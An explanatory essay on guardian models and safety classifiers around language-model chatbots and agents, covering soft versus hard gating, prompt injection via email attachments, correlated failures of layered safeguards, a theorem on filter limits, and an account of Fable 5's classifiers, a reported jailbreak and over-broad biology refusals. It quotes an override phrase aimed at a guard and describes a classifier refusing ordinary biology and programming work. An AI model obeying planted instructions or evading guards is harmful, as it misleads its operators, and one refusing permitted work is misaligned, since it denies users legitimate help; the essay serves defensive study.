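One objection to soft gating is that it relies on the model that needs protection. If an attacker has manipulated the primary model, it may also ignore the guardian's advice. The advice sits in the same prompt as the attacker's text, so a customer could try to override it by writing "ignore any suggestions from a guard model".

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* addresses this with a proof but doesn't test it. Let β be the highest probability that the primary model gives a forbidden answer after a warning. If risk is measured from 0 to 1, then

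risk with soft gating ≤ risk with hard gating + β

This is sound, but it helps only if β is small. The paper argues that β is tiny in practice because a specific explanation makes a refusal more likely, but it reports no measured value. It also notes that a developer can bring β to zero by forcing the answer to begin as a refusal, but doing so is a return to hard gating.

The paper gives a formula for estimating β from a sample. If the airline tested 1,000 flagged prompts and the chatbot ignored the warning in 20 of them, the observed rate would be 2%. The formula adds a margin of √(ln 40 / 2,000), or 4.3 percentage points, so the airline could be 95% confident that β is below 6.3%. But this estimate holds only if future prompts resemble the sample. Attackers look for unusual prompts that make the chatbot ignore the warning, so their success rate could be far higher.

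Tests on agents suggest that the objection is serious. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. For instance, an attachment to a customer's email might tell an airline's agent to refund a different booking. Existing guardrails detected 58.6% of the attacks on average. But fewer than 37.3% of the detected attacks failed, and the agent rarely completed the user's original task. A correct warning therefore isn't enough to make an agent behave safely, though advice written for the agent might work better than the allow-or-block verdicts these guardrails mostly produced.

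In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared advice with enforcement more directly. A second model predicted the consequences of an agent's next action. In one setting, the agent could ask for the prediction and was free to ignore it. In the other, the software blocked actions with bad predicted consequences and made the agent propose another action. The table gives safety scores out of 100 on digital office tasks.

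| Agent's model | No prediction | Optional advice | Enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Advice lowered the score for two of the four models, while enforcement raised it for all four. The agents often didn't request advice, whereas GuardAdvisor's advice goes into the prompt automatically, so this isn't quite a test of soft gating as described above. Enforcement used about six times as many tokens as running without prediction, and GLM's task completion score fell from 85.7 to 77.3. On simulated household tasks, enforcement didn't consistently make the agents safer.

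An agent can also get a high safety score by doing almost nothing. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions for Qwen, its safety score rose to 90.1 but its task completion score fell to 13.7.

### Rewriting the answer or the plan

A developer can hold back a flagged answer and use the guardian model's explanation to improve it. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), an answer that scores below a threshold goes to a separate model, which rewrites it using feedback on what was wrong. The developer can also return the feedback to the original model. The university chatbot in *Carolina Guide* automatically corrects minor violations and rejects answers with major ones.

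For the bereavement answer, rewriting gives the best result in the table at the start of this section, provided that the rewriting model has the fare policy. But a false positive does more damage with rewriting than with hard gating. If the guardian model flags the correct answer "We cancelled your flight, so we will refund it", the rewriting model might turn it into a denial. A customer who reads a confident denial may give up on money the airline owes her, whereas she would know to ask someone else if she read "I can't help with that". The airline should check the rewritten answer and keep the original in its logs.

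Agents can revise their plans in a similar way. *ToolSafe* (2026) reports that stopping an agent as soon as a guardrail detects an attack improves safety, but the agent completes noticeably fewer legitimate tasks. Returning feedback to the agent improved both safety and task completion. Designs differ in how much feedback they give the agent. *StepGuard* (2026) blocks an unsafe tool call and asks the agent to reconsider without passing on the guardian model's reasons, while *RAIL Guard* produces an explanation with each verdict.

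Sun and colleagues built a guardian model that chooses between "proceed", "update" and "refuse". In the email attachment example, "update" would be advice to drop the planted refund and continue with the one the customer requested. The agent then proposes a new action, which the guardian model checks, up to three times. The software carries out an action only after a "proceed", so an agent that ignores the advice can carry out the bad plan only if the guardian model misses the problem.

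Across four agents, this cut the average success rate of prompt injections from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised the completion of legitimate tasks from 28.5% to 68.6%. With an untrained guardian model, the same system let through about 5.5% of attacks but completed only 26% of tasks. Training the guardian model to save the legitimate part of a task therefore made it miss more attacks, though most developers would probably accept that in exchange for the extra completed tasks. The repeated checks also take time, and the airline would have to decide whether a customer can wait for them.

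### Passing the case to a person

An employee can look up the booking, ask the customer a question and make an exception, none of which a guardian model can do. The main problem with having employees review flags is the time it takes. In the earlier example with 10,000 answers, the guardian model raised about 108 flags, of which 8 were correct. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 3.6 hours, most of it spent on false alarms.

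An airline can manage that workload, but the delay may be a problem. A refund can usually wait until morning, so holding a flagged refund command for an employee does little harm and prevents an expensive mistake. But the customer who flies tonight needs to know the rule before she boards. The chatbot could immediately give her the stock refusal and a link to the fare policy, then move her to the front of the queue to talk to an employee.

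## Why keep the policy outside the primary model, and how separate is it?

The airline wouldn't need warnings, rewrites or review queues if its chatbot always followed the refund policy. Developers have got better at training primary models to follow content policies, but many still add a guardian model. They give several reasons, some better supported than others. Keeping the policy outside the primary model lets a developer change it without retraining that model, set different policies for different customers, and measure how well the check works on its own. A second model may also catch what the first lets through.

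### Changing the policy without retraining

With a guardian model, as Turing Post puts it, "you don't need to hard-code every rule in the primary model". Training a rule into a model takes much longer than editing a written one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains a policy into a model. OpenAI adds the written policy to a prompt, has a reasoning model consult it and answer, and then deletes the policy from the training example. The new model learns to give the answer the policy calls for without having the policy in its prompt. If the policy changes, OpenAI has to produce new examples and train again.

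A second model can catch a wrong answer before it reaches the customer if the airline's chatbot misreads its instructions or a customer talks it out of them. Flexibility alone is a weak reason to add one, because the refund policy would be just as easy to edit in the chatbot's own instructions.

Editing only the guardian model's copy of the policy also works better for tightening a rule than for loosening it, because a guardian model that blocks answers can't make the primary model say something it refuses to say or gets wrong. Suppose the airline extends its refund window from 24 to 48 hours and edits only that copy. The guardian model stops flagging refunds on the second day, but the chatbot still follows the old rule and turns those customers down. If the airline shortens the window instead, the guardian model can catch the chatbot's outdated promises.

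Even a new prohibition works only if the guardian model applies the text it receives. DynaGuard often failed to do this in Li and colleagues' test with deleted rules.

### One model, many customers

A hospital, a games company and an airline may all rent the same primary model, so cloud companies sell checks that each customer can adjust. According to Nguyen and colleagues, customers of Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails choose categories such as hate or violence and can describe a policy in ordinary language. Databricks, a data and AI company, lets customers turn built-in classifiers on or off and attach their own. Training a separate version of a large model for each customer would cost far more, which is a strong argument for keeping the policy outside the model.

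The primary model still keeps whatever policy its developer trained into it. Under hard gating, the stricter of the two policies always applies. If the airline used an off-the-shelf guard that flags every question about firearms, hard gating would block a customer's question about how to pack a hunting rifle. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* proposes soft gating for this reason.

### Measuring the check on its own

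A guardian model returns a label, so a developer can run it over a file of old exchanges and count its mistakes. Testing a policy built into the primary model takes more work, because the model has to write answers and a person or another model has to judge them. Yuan and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 9,000 prompts and had a reasoning model grade them all, and they would have to repeat both steps to test the next model.

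A guardian model's results can carry over when the primary model changes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around two older chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2. One safeguard, a guardian model with 8 billion parameters, blocked 96 to 98% of harmful prompts in three kinds of test. Its figures were identical for both chat models because it read the prompts without using the model it protected. A probe in a middle layer of the chat model blocked none of the prompts from one kind of attack on Vicuna but 49% on Llama 2. A developer who relies on a probe therefore has to retest it with every new primary model.

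However, a guardian model that does well on a public test may do worse on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten guardian models and reports that one scored 57.2 percentage points lower on new prompts than on public test prompts. The paper suggests that the model was overfitted to public tests, or that the test questions had leaked into its training data.

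Testing safeguards separately also doesn't show how the whole system will perform. From the results for each safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated that all seven together would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but the combined system refused 83%. More attacks also got through than the separate results implied, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The airline can choose a guardian model by testing it alone, but it has to test the guardian model and the chatbot together to find out what customers will get.

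### What training can do that a guardian model can't

The primary model has the whole conversation, its instructions and any retrieved documents. Because it also writes the answer, it can leave out one dangerous detail and keep the rest. A guardian model that only allows or blocks has to accept or reject the whole answer.

OpenAI teaches this with a method called safe completion. It replaced training that taught the model either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of that approach with two prompts for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, both requests for the electrical details needed to set off a fireworks material from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused when it was worded more bluntly.

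GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, withheld the figures even from the user who phrased the request in technical terms. It referred the user to fireworks safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety. The reward multiplies them:

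reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example, a full answer with dangerous details scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview with safe alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. Minor violations get a safety score between 0 and 1, so they reduce the reward, but not to zero.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to suit the method. The old policy was based on whether the user was asking for instructions, and the new one is based on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not a working method. If the user announces an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even the overview.

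To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completions and one with refusal training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer more helpful in 30%. Helpfulness therefore improved much more than safety. In the automatic grading, the safe-completion model even did slightly worse on openly malicious prompts about wrongdoing.

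GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On biology prompts, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model, so safe completions may explain only part of this difference.

Researchers have since tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. The grieving customer would benefit from an answer such as "I can't offer the discount after you travel, but you can still request it now."

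### Why developers use both

Even with safe completions, reviewers judged about one answer in ten unsafe. The prompts were about illicit behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower, but safe completions are still not reliable enough where a single unsafe answer could do serious damage. Nguyen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, with guardrails as a backup when the trained model fails, especially under new kinds of attack.

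OpenAI trained the policy into GPT-5 but still uses checks outside its models. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI runs a cascade that starts with a fast classifier for high-risk topics such as biology.

Training or clear instructions can shape every answer, including its tone and what it leaves out. A guardian model is better suited to blocking a short list of things that must not get through, such as weapons instructions or, for the airline, promises of refunds it doesn't owe.

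Improving the primary model lowers the guardian model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In the earlier example with 10,000 answers, precision was about 7%. If a better chatbot breaks the refund rule twice instead of ten times, the guardian model still raises about 100 false alarms, but its correct flags drop from 8 to an average of 1.6. Its precision falls below 2%, even though it catches the same share of violations and wrongly flags the same share of acceptable answers. The airline should probably raise the threshold when it improves the chatbot.

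### What "separate" can mean

A guardian model is by definition a separate component of the system, but it and the primary model may have the same base model (the general-purpose model a developer starts from), similar training data or the same operator. A probe also reads the primary model's activations.

| Guard and primary model | Own weights? | Base model | Training data for the check | Who runs the check | Reads activations? |
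|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 checking Llama 4 Scout | Yes, adapted from Scout's | Same | Meta's safety data, on top of Scout's training | Whoever deploys it | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier checking Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Different, same company | Examples generated from Anthropic's rules | Anthropic | No |
| Probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Very few, useless without Sonnet | Same | Largely the same as the classifier's | Anthropic | Yes |
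| Guard bought from another company | Yes | Often different | Chosen by the seller | Seller or buyer | Usually not |

Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down version of Llama 4 Scout, the model in the first row. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model, so it contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. One shared expert processes every token. Turing Post reports that Meta kept only this shared expert, then trained the resulting model further to classify content. Anything Scout learned badly could remain in the part Meta kept.

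How separate the guard is depends on the model it checks, though. If the airline uses Llama Guard 4 to check a Claude chatbot, the guard comes from a different company and has a different base model.

Buying the guardian from another company doesn't guarantee a different base model either. Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard from Alibaba's Qwen3, so an airline that adds DynaGuard to a Qwen3 chatbot uses the same base model for both. DynaGuard also learned from GPT-4o's labels, so it may share some of GPT-4o's mistakes. Anthropic's probes have a similar dependency. For a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham and colleagues took the training labels from a classifier they had built from the same model.

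Having its own weights doesn't protect a guardian model from attacks meant for the primary model, because the attacker's text reaches both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* describes versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron safety model and IBM's Granite Guardian that wrote harmful content when they should have been classifying it, including disinformation articles and guides to manipulating people. Both models started as general-purpose language models and could evidently still behave like them.

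For this reason a guardian model also needs separate permissions. Turing Post advises against having it share all of an agent's authority. The airline's guardian model has to read refund commands, but it doesn't need permission to issue them.

### When both models miss the same attack

Shared weaknesses can cancel most of the benefit of a second model. Suppose the primary model fails on 2% of attacks and the guardian model misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of attacks. If every attack that defeats the primary model also gets past the guardian model, both fail on 2%, the same rate as the primary model alone.

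Most real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With independent errors, ρ is 0 and only the first term is left. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both fail | Guardian model's miss rate on attacks that beat the primary model |
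|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.41% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1.02% | 51% |
| Highest possible | 2.00% | 100% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 quadruples the number of attacks that get through. The last column matters most to a buyer, because the advertised miss rate of 5% is an average over all attacks, including the great majority that the primary model would have refused anyway.

False refusals, by contrast, increase when the two models make different mistakes. If the primary model wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests and the guardian model wrongly blocks 2%, customers have 3% of their harmless requests refused when the guardian model's mistakes all overlap with the primary model's, and 5% when none do. A guardian model that differs a lot from the primary model may therefore stop more attacks but also annoy more customers.

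There is little evidence on how strongly such failures correlate in practice. Alotaibi and Ahmed looked for shared failures among their seven safeguards, using 100 harmful requests. Because some requests are easier to get answered than others, they set a baseline by running the same attack several times against Vicuna with no safeguards. Successes in pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Pairs of safeguards, excluding the guardian model, had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, so they failed together no more than the attack's repeatability would predict. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association.

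Pairs that included the guardian model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but the guardian model let through too few attacks for these low figures to be reassuring. It cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. With another method, in which a language model kept rewriting its own attack prompts, 19% of attacks succeeded. The correlations also come from attacks tailored to each safeguard in turn, so they show whether the same requests are vulnerable, not whether one prompt would get past two safeguards. The formula needs the correlation for identical prompts.

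Models may be less likely to fail together if they read different things, since Anthropic's probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. But this result compares one check with another, so it doesn't measure how often a check fails on the attacks that defeat the primary model.

Models from different suppliers may still have similar weaknesses. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compared how often attacks succeeded against pairs of models in five categories of harm. For most pairs of small models, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.97, so they tended to be weak in the same categories. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was an exception. This is at most weak evidence about guardian models, because each correlation rests on only five data points and the paper tested only primary models.

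*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines checks on agents' actions, using language models from different companies as judges. Three of the judges were between 83.6% and 85.2% accurate on one set of examples. Judges with such similar accuracy could make the same mistakes or completely different ones, so the airline can't use accuracy alone to choose which two to combine.

The airline can measure the overlap in its own system without the formula. It could run 10,000 attacks on the chatbot, keep the 200 or so that succeed, and give only those to the guardian model. If the guardian model misses 60 of them, both models have failed on 0.6% of the attacks. An attacker who knows about both models could succeed more often by searching for prompts that get past the two together, so the airline should also attack the complete system.

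### A theorem about cheap filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a filter that runs outside a language model can ever be guaranteed to work. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* considered filters with unlimited time, while Ball and colleagues mainly consider the practical limit that guardian models usually run on much less compute than the models they protect.

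Their main theorem is about filters that read prompts, and it makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs significantly faster than the primary model.
- Its developer can try out prompts on the primary model, but the filter can't use the model's weights or activations.
- Harmless prompts are highly varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through. (Otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.)
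- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have several candidates, which depend on unproven assumptions.

Under these assumptions, there are language models that no such filter can protect. For any source of varied harmless prompts, someone could build a model and a method of writing attack prompts that make it produce harmful output, and the filter couldn't tell those prompts from the harmless ones. The main condition, according to lecture notes from MIT (2026), is that the filter is "substantially cheaper than the model it guards".

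The theorem proves that some models are vulnerable, but not that all are. The 2025 paper concedes that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply in the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, that an outside body might have to filter models without knowing what is inside them. Such a filter would need to work on every model, so one counterexample rules out a guarantee. This is a fair argument about regulators, but it matters less to a developer that knows its own model well, and it doesn't estimate how often Llama Guard 4 would fail as a filter for any existing chatbot.

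The theorem also doesn't cover filters as powerful as the primary model. The 2025 paper argues that someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe, and if they could, they might as well use it as the primary model. But a guardian model has a narrower job than a chatbot. A large model that only answers "yes" or "no" may be easier to trust than one that writes to customers, though the theorem doesn't settle this.

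A second result covers filters that read answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the primary model, but only when the harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Most false refund promises are easy to recognise, since an employee with the policy and the booking could check one in a minute.

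Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) covered the work for general readers, but its headline is broader than the theorem. Ball and colleagues also go beyond the theorem when they conclude in 2026 that the compute used for safety "must match or exceed" the compute used for capability. They prove that an outside filter that uses less compute than the model can't be guaranteed to work for every model. This doesn't imply that a filter with equal compute would be guaranteed to work, or that a smaller filter isn't worth having.

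The theorem doesn't apply to Anthropic's final system, because that system's probe reads the primary model's activations. But access to activations doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch harmful prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe caught 89% of plainly harmful prompts to Vicuna but none of those that an attacker had reworked.

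## Who sets the policy, and who checks that it is enforced?

For the most capable models, the developer writes the policy and does most of the checking, but the US government has started to intervene. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or provide infrastructure. Anthropic says the two are the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. The policy that Anthropic's classifiers enforce for a customer therefore largely determines what that customer can get from the model.

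Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. At launch, flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no requests sent to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. In tests of cyberattack skills, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, but the tests didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones, which would make three policies for one model.

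Over the next two months, both Anthropic and the US government changed who could use the model and for what.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out | Anthropic |
| 10 June | A hidden safeguard on AI development became visible | Anthropic, after complaints |
| 12 June | Export controls barred foreign nationals, and both models went offline for everyone | US government, then Anthropic |
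| 26 June | Some US organisations could use Mythos 5 again | US government |
| 30 June | The export controls ended | US government |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a new cyber classifier | Anthropic |
| 7 August | Anthropic announced narrower biology restrictions | Anthropic |

### Why the US government stepped in

The export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. CyberScoop reported that another cybersecurity researcher had claimed a jailbreak. It also reported that the Trump administration reasoned that if researchers in the US could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

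The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users. Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days.

Anthropic disputes how much the bypass mattered. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check it.

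Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. It says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the extra false positives. The 99% figure applies to a single known technique, so it's a poor guide to how the classifier would handle a new one.

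The government's controls applied to the models, but the fix Anthropic describes was a better classifier. In practice, the government made the model's release depend on the strength of an external filter. Programmers also got a stricter filter because of a bypass that, in Anthropic's view, had exposed only routine defensive work.

Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account of CAISI's view doesn't include the tests' methods or results. The verdict on the old safeguards is surprising, because the same department had imposed the export controls after researchers got past those safeguards.

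Other outsiders had tested the classifiers before the release. Outside researchers looked for flaws in a bug bounty that ran for over 1,000 hours, but they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. These results are compatible with Amazon's, since Anthropic describes Amazon's technique as narrow. But a narrow jailbreak was enough to take the model offline, so finding no universal jailbreak is a weaker assurance than it sounds.

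### Harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin" and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin works like a lower threshold. Suppose a classifier scores a request to patch a known flaw at 0.35, a request to search a program for unknown flaws at 0.6, and a request to build a chain of attacks at 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the second and third requests. A threshold of 0.3 also blocks the harmless patch request, but it makes the classifier harder to evade. An attacker who rewords the search request so that it scores 0.4 would get past the higher threshold but not the lower one. To get the attack-chain request through, the attacker would have to lower its score by at least 0.65 instead of 0.45.

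A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may therefore unlock only requests that were harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and puts every bypass of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in this category. Narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one harmful behaviour, are more serious, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious.

Anthropic published the four categories of the classifiers' written policy after Fable 5 returned. Something is "dual use" if both attackers and defenders have a use for it.

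| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
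| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, though the safety margin catches some |

Whether a flag is a mistake depends on whose policy is the standard. The airline's security engineer, who wanted an attack to test her own fix, would call the flag on her request a false positive. Under Anthropic's policy the classifier was right, because the policy blocks writing exploits whatever the purpose. Anthropic accepts that security professionals do such work routinely. It distinguishes this work from a crime by who is doing it and with whose permission, but a classifier can't establish either from the text of a request.

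The safety margin creates a second gap, between the written policy and the policy users experience. Debugging is on the benign list, but Anthropic knew its July classifier would flag debugging more often. Anyone checking whether Anthropic enforces its policy would have to decide which of these two policies to use.

One of the rules also depends on other companies' models. Fable 5 may look for vulnerabilities that widely available models can find, but not for those that only a much more capable model would spot. A user would ask it to check a file for flaws in the same words either way, so a guardian model would need information that isn't in the conversation, as it would with the false promise about bereavement fares. Here, it would need to know what other companies' models can currently do. As those models improve, Anthropic should in principle allow more requests under the same rule.

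### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic blames part of June's trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria:

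| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

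The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

Capability gain matters most, because a zero there makes the overall rating CJS-0, whatever the other scores are. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before the flaw became public in December 2021 would have scored as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

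By this reasoning, Amazon's bypass would presumably have started at CJS-0, since Anthropic says that weaker models could do everything the bypass unlocked. The scale that Anthropic and its partners drafted would then have classed the incident as informational, even though it took Anthropic's best public model offline. That rating may well be right about the immediate danger. But a bypass is also evidence about how well the classifier works, and the same trick might work on a more dangerous request. The draft's breadth criterion covers this, but reviewers don't reach it if the capability gain is zero. They could still use their discretion to raise the level.

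Any scale is useful only if people report what they find. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the programme as more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models it affects. But the programme pays nothing and doesn't cover jailbreaks for chemical or biological weapons. According to AI Frontiers, most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which makes outside checking harder.

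### How Anthropic rewrote the biology rules

Fable 5's biology restrictions drew more ridicule than its cyber ones. The Verge asked it schoolbook questions after the launch, and Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI na świecie nie chce mówić o katarze. "Za duże ryzyko"* (2026) relayed the results in Polish. Fable 5 wouldn't answer questions about mitochondria, cell membranes, hay fever, asthma drugs or how mRNA vaccines work. It did answer questions about DNA and cancer, and explained what TNT is and how armies have used chlorine as a weapon. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after launch but got a normal answer soon afterwards.

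The complaints resumed when the model came back in July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected screenshots from users, one of whom had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Such screenshots show that the classifier made absurd mistakes, but they don't show how often, because people don't post the questions that weren't blocked.

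The restrictions also affected people who weren't asking about biology. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from sequencing data. He wanted Fable 5 to help rewrite it in another programming language, but the classifier flagged his detailed instructions at once. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) recalls that he first wanted to know why. The task was ordinary programming, so the program's subject probably set off the classifier.

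According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knowingly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's tests had suggested that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the restrictions. It rewrote the classifier's written rules, called its constitution, to describe the harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules and checked that it still generally reacted to harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

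The post describes no change to the primary model, so the model that passed the mitochondria question to Opus 4.8 in June is apparently the same one that answers it in August. This is a good practical example of why to keep the policy outside the primary model. The change still took several weeks. Anthropic's classifier learns its rules in training, so the company couldn't just edit a paragraph, as the airline could with a guardian model that reads the refund policy each time.

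The 85% figure gives a rough idea of how broad the old classifier was. Suppose it caused 1,000 fallbacks and the new one causes 150 on the same requests. If the new classifier still catches every restricted request that the old one caught, at most 150 of the original 1,000 concerned anything the new rules restrict, so the old classifier's precision under those rules was at most 15%. But fallbacks could also have dropped because the new classifier misses dangerous requests that the old one caught. Anthropic gives no figure for those misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop, if any, they account for.

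Researchers gained much less than students and patients did. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still doesn't help with dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, shows why this boundary is hard to draw. Scientists developed the drug by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash, and a classifier strict enough to stop a poisoner could easily have stopped them too.

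### Who else could write the rules?

Anthropic wrote the biology rules, chose which experts to consult and measured the result. This is fairly typical of rules about severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published protocols for handling such risks, including safeguards for models in use. Companies began publishing these protocols voluntarily in 2023, though METR's comparison now mentions guidance from the EU's AI Act as well.

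A business that builds on someone else's model can add rules but usually can't remove the developer's. If the airline had built its chatbot on Fable 5 in June, both the airline's refund policy and Anthropic's biology policy would have applied to its customers. A passenger who asked before a trip how Ebola spreads might have set off the biology classifier, because The Verge found that question was blocked. The airline could have arranged a fallback model for blocked questions, but it couldn't have changed Anthropic's rule.

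It makes sense for the developer to set the policy on weapons, because an airline has no expertise in virology, and if customers could set their own limits, some would soon want none. Refund policy is better left to the airline, since Anthropic doesn't know what the airline owes its passengers.

A third possibility is a shared hazard taxonomy, such as the one from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. If several guardian models use the same categories, a buyer can compare them on the same test, and a small company doesn't have to write its own definition of hate speech. But the taxonomy wouldn't cover the airline's refunds, and someone would still have to decide how strictly to apply the shared categories. Two developers could adopt the same definition of biological harm but set different safety margins, and a student asking about mitochondria could then get very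 different answers from their systems.

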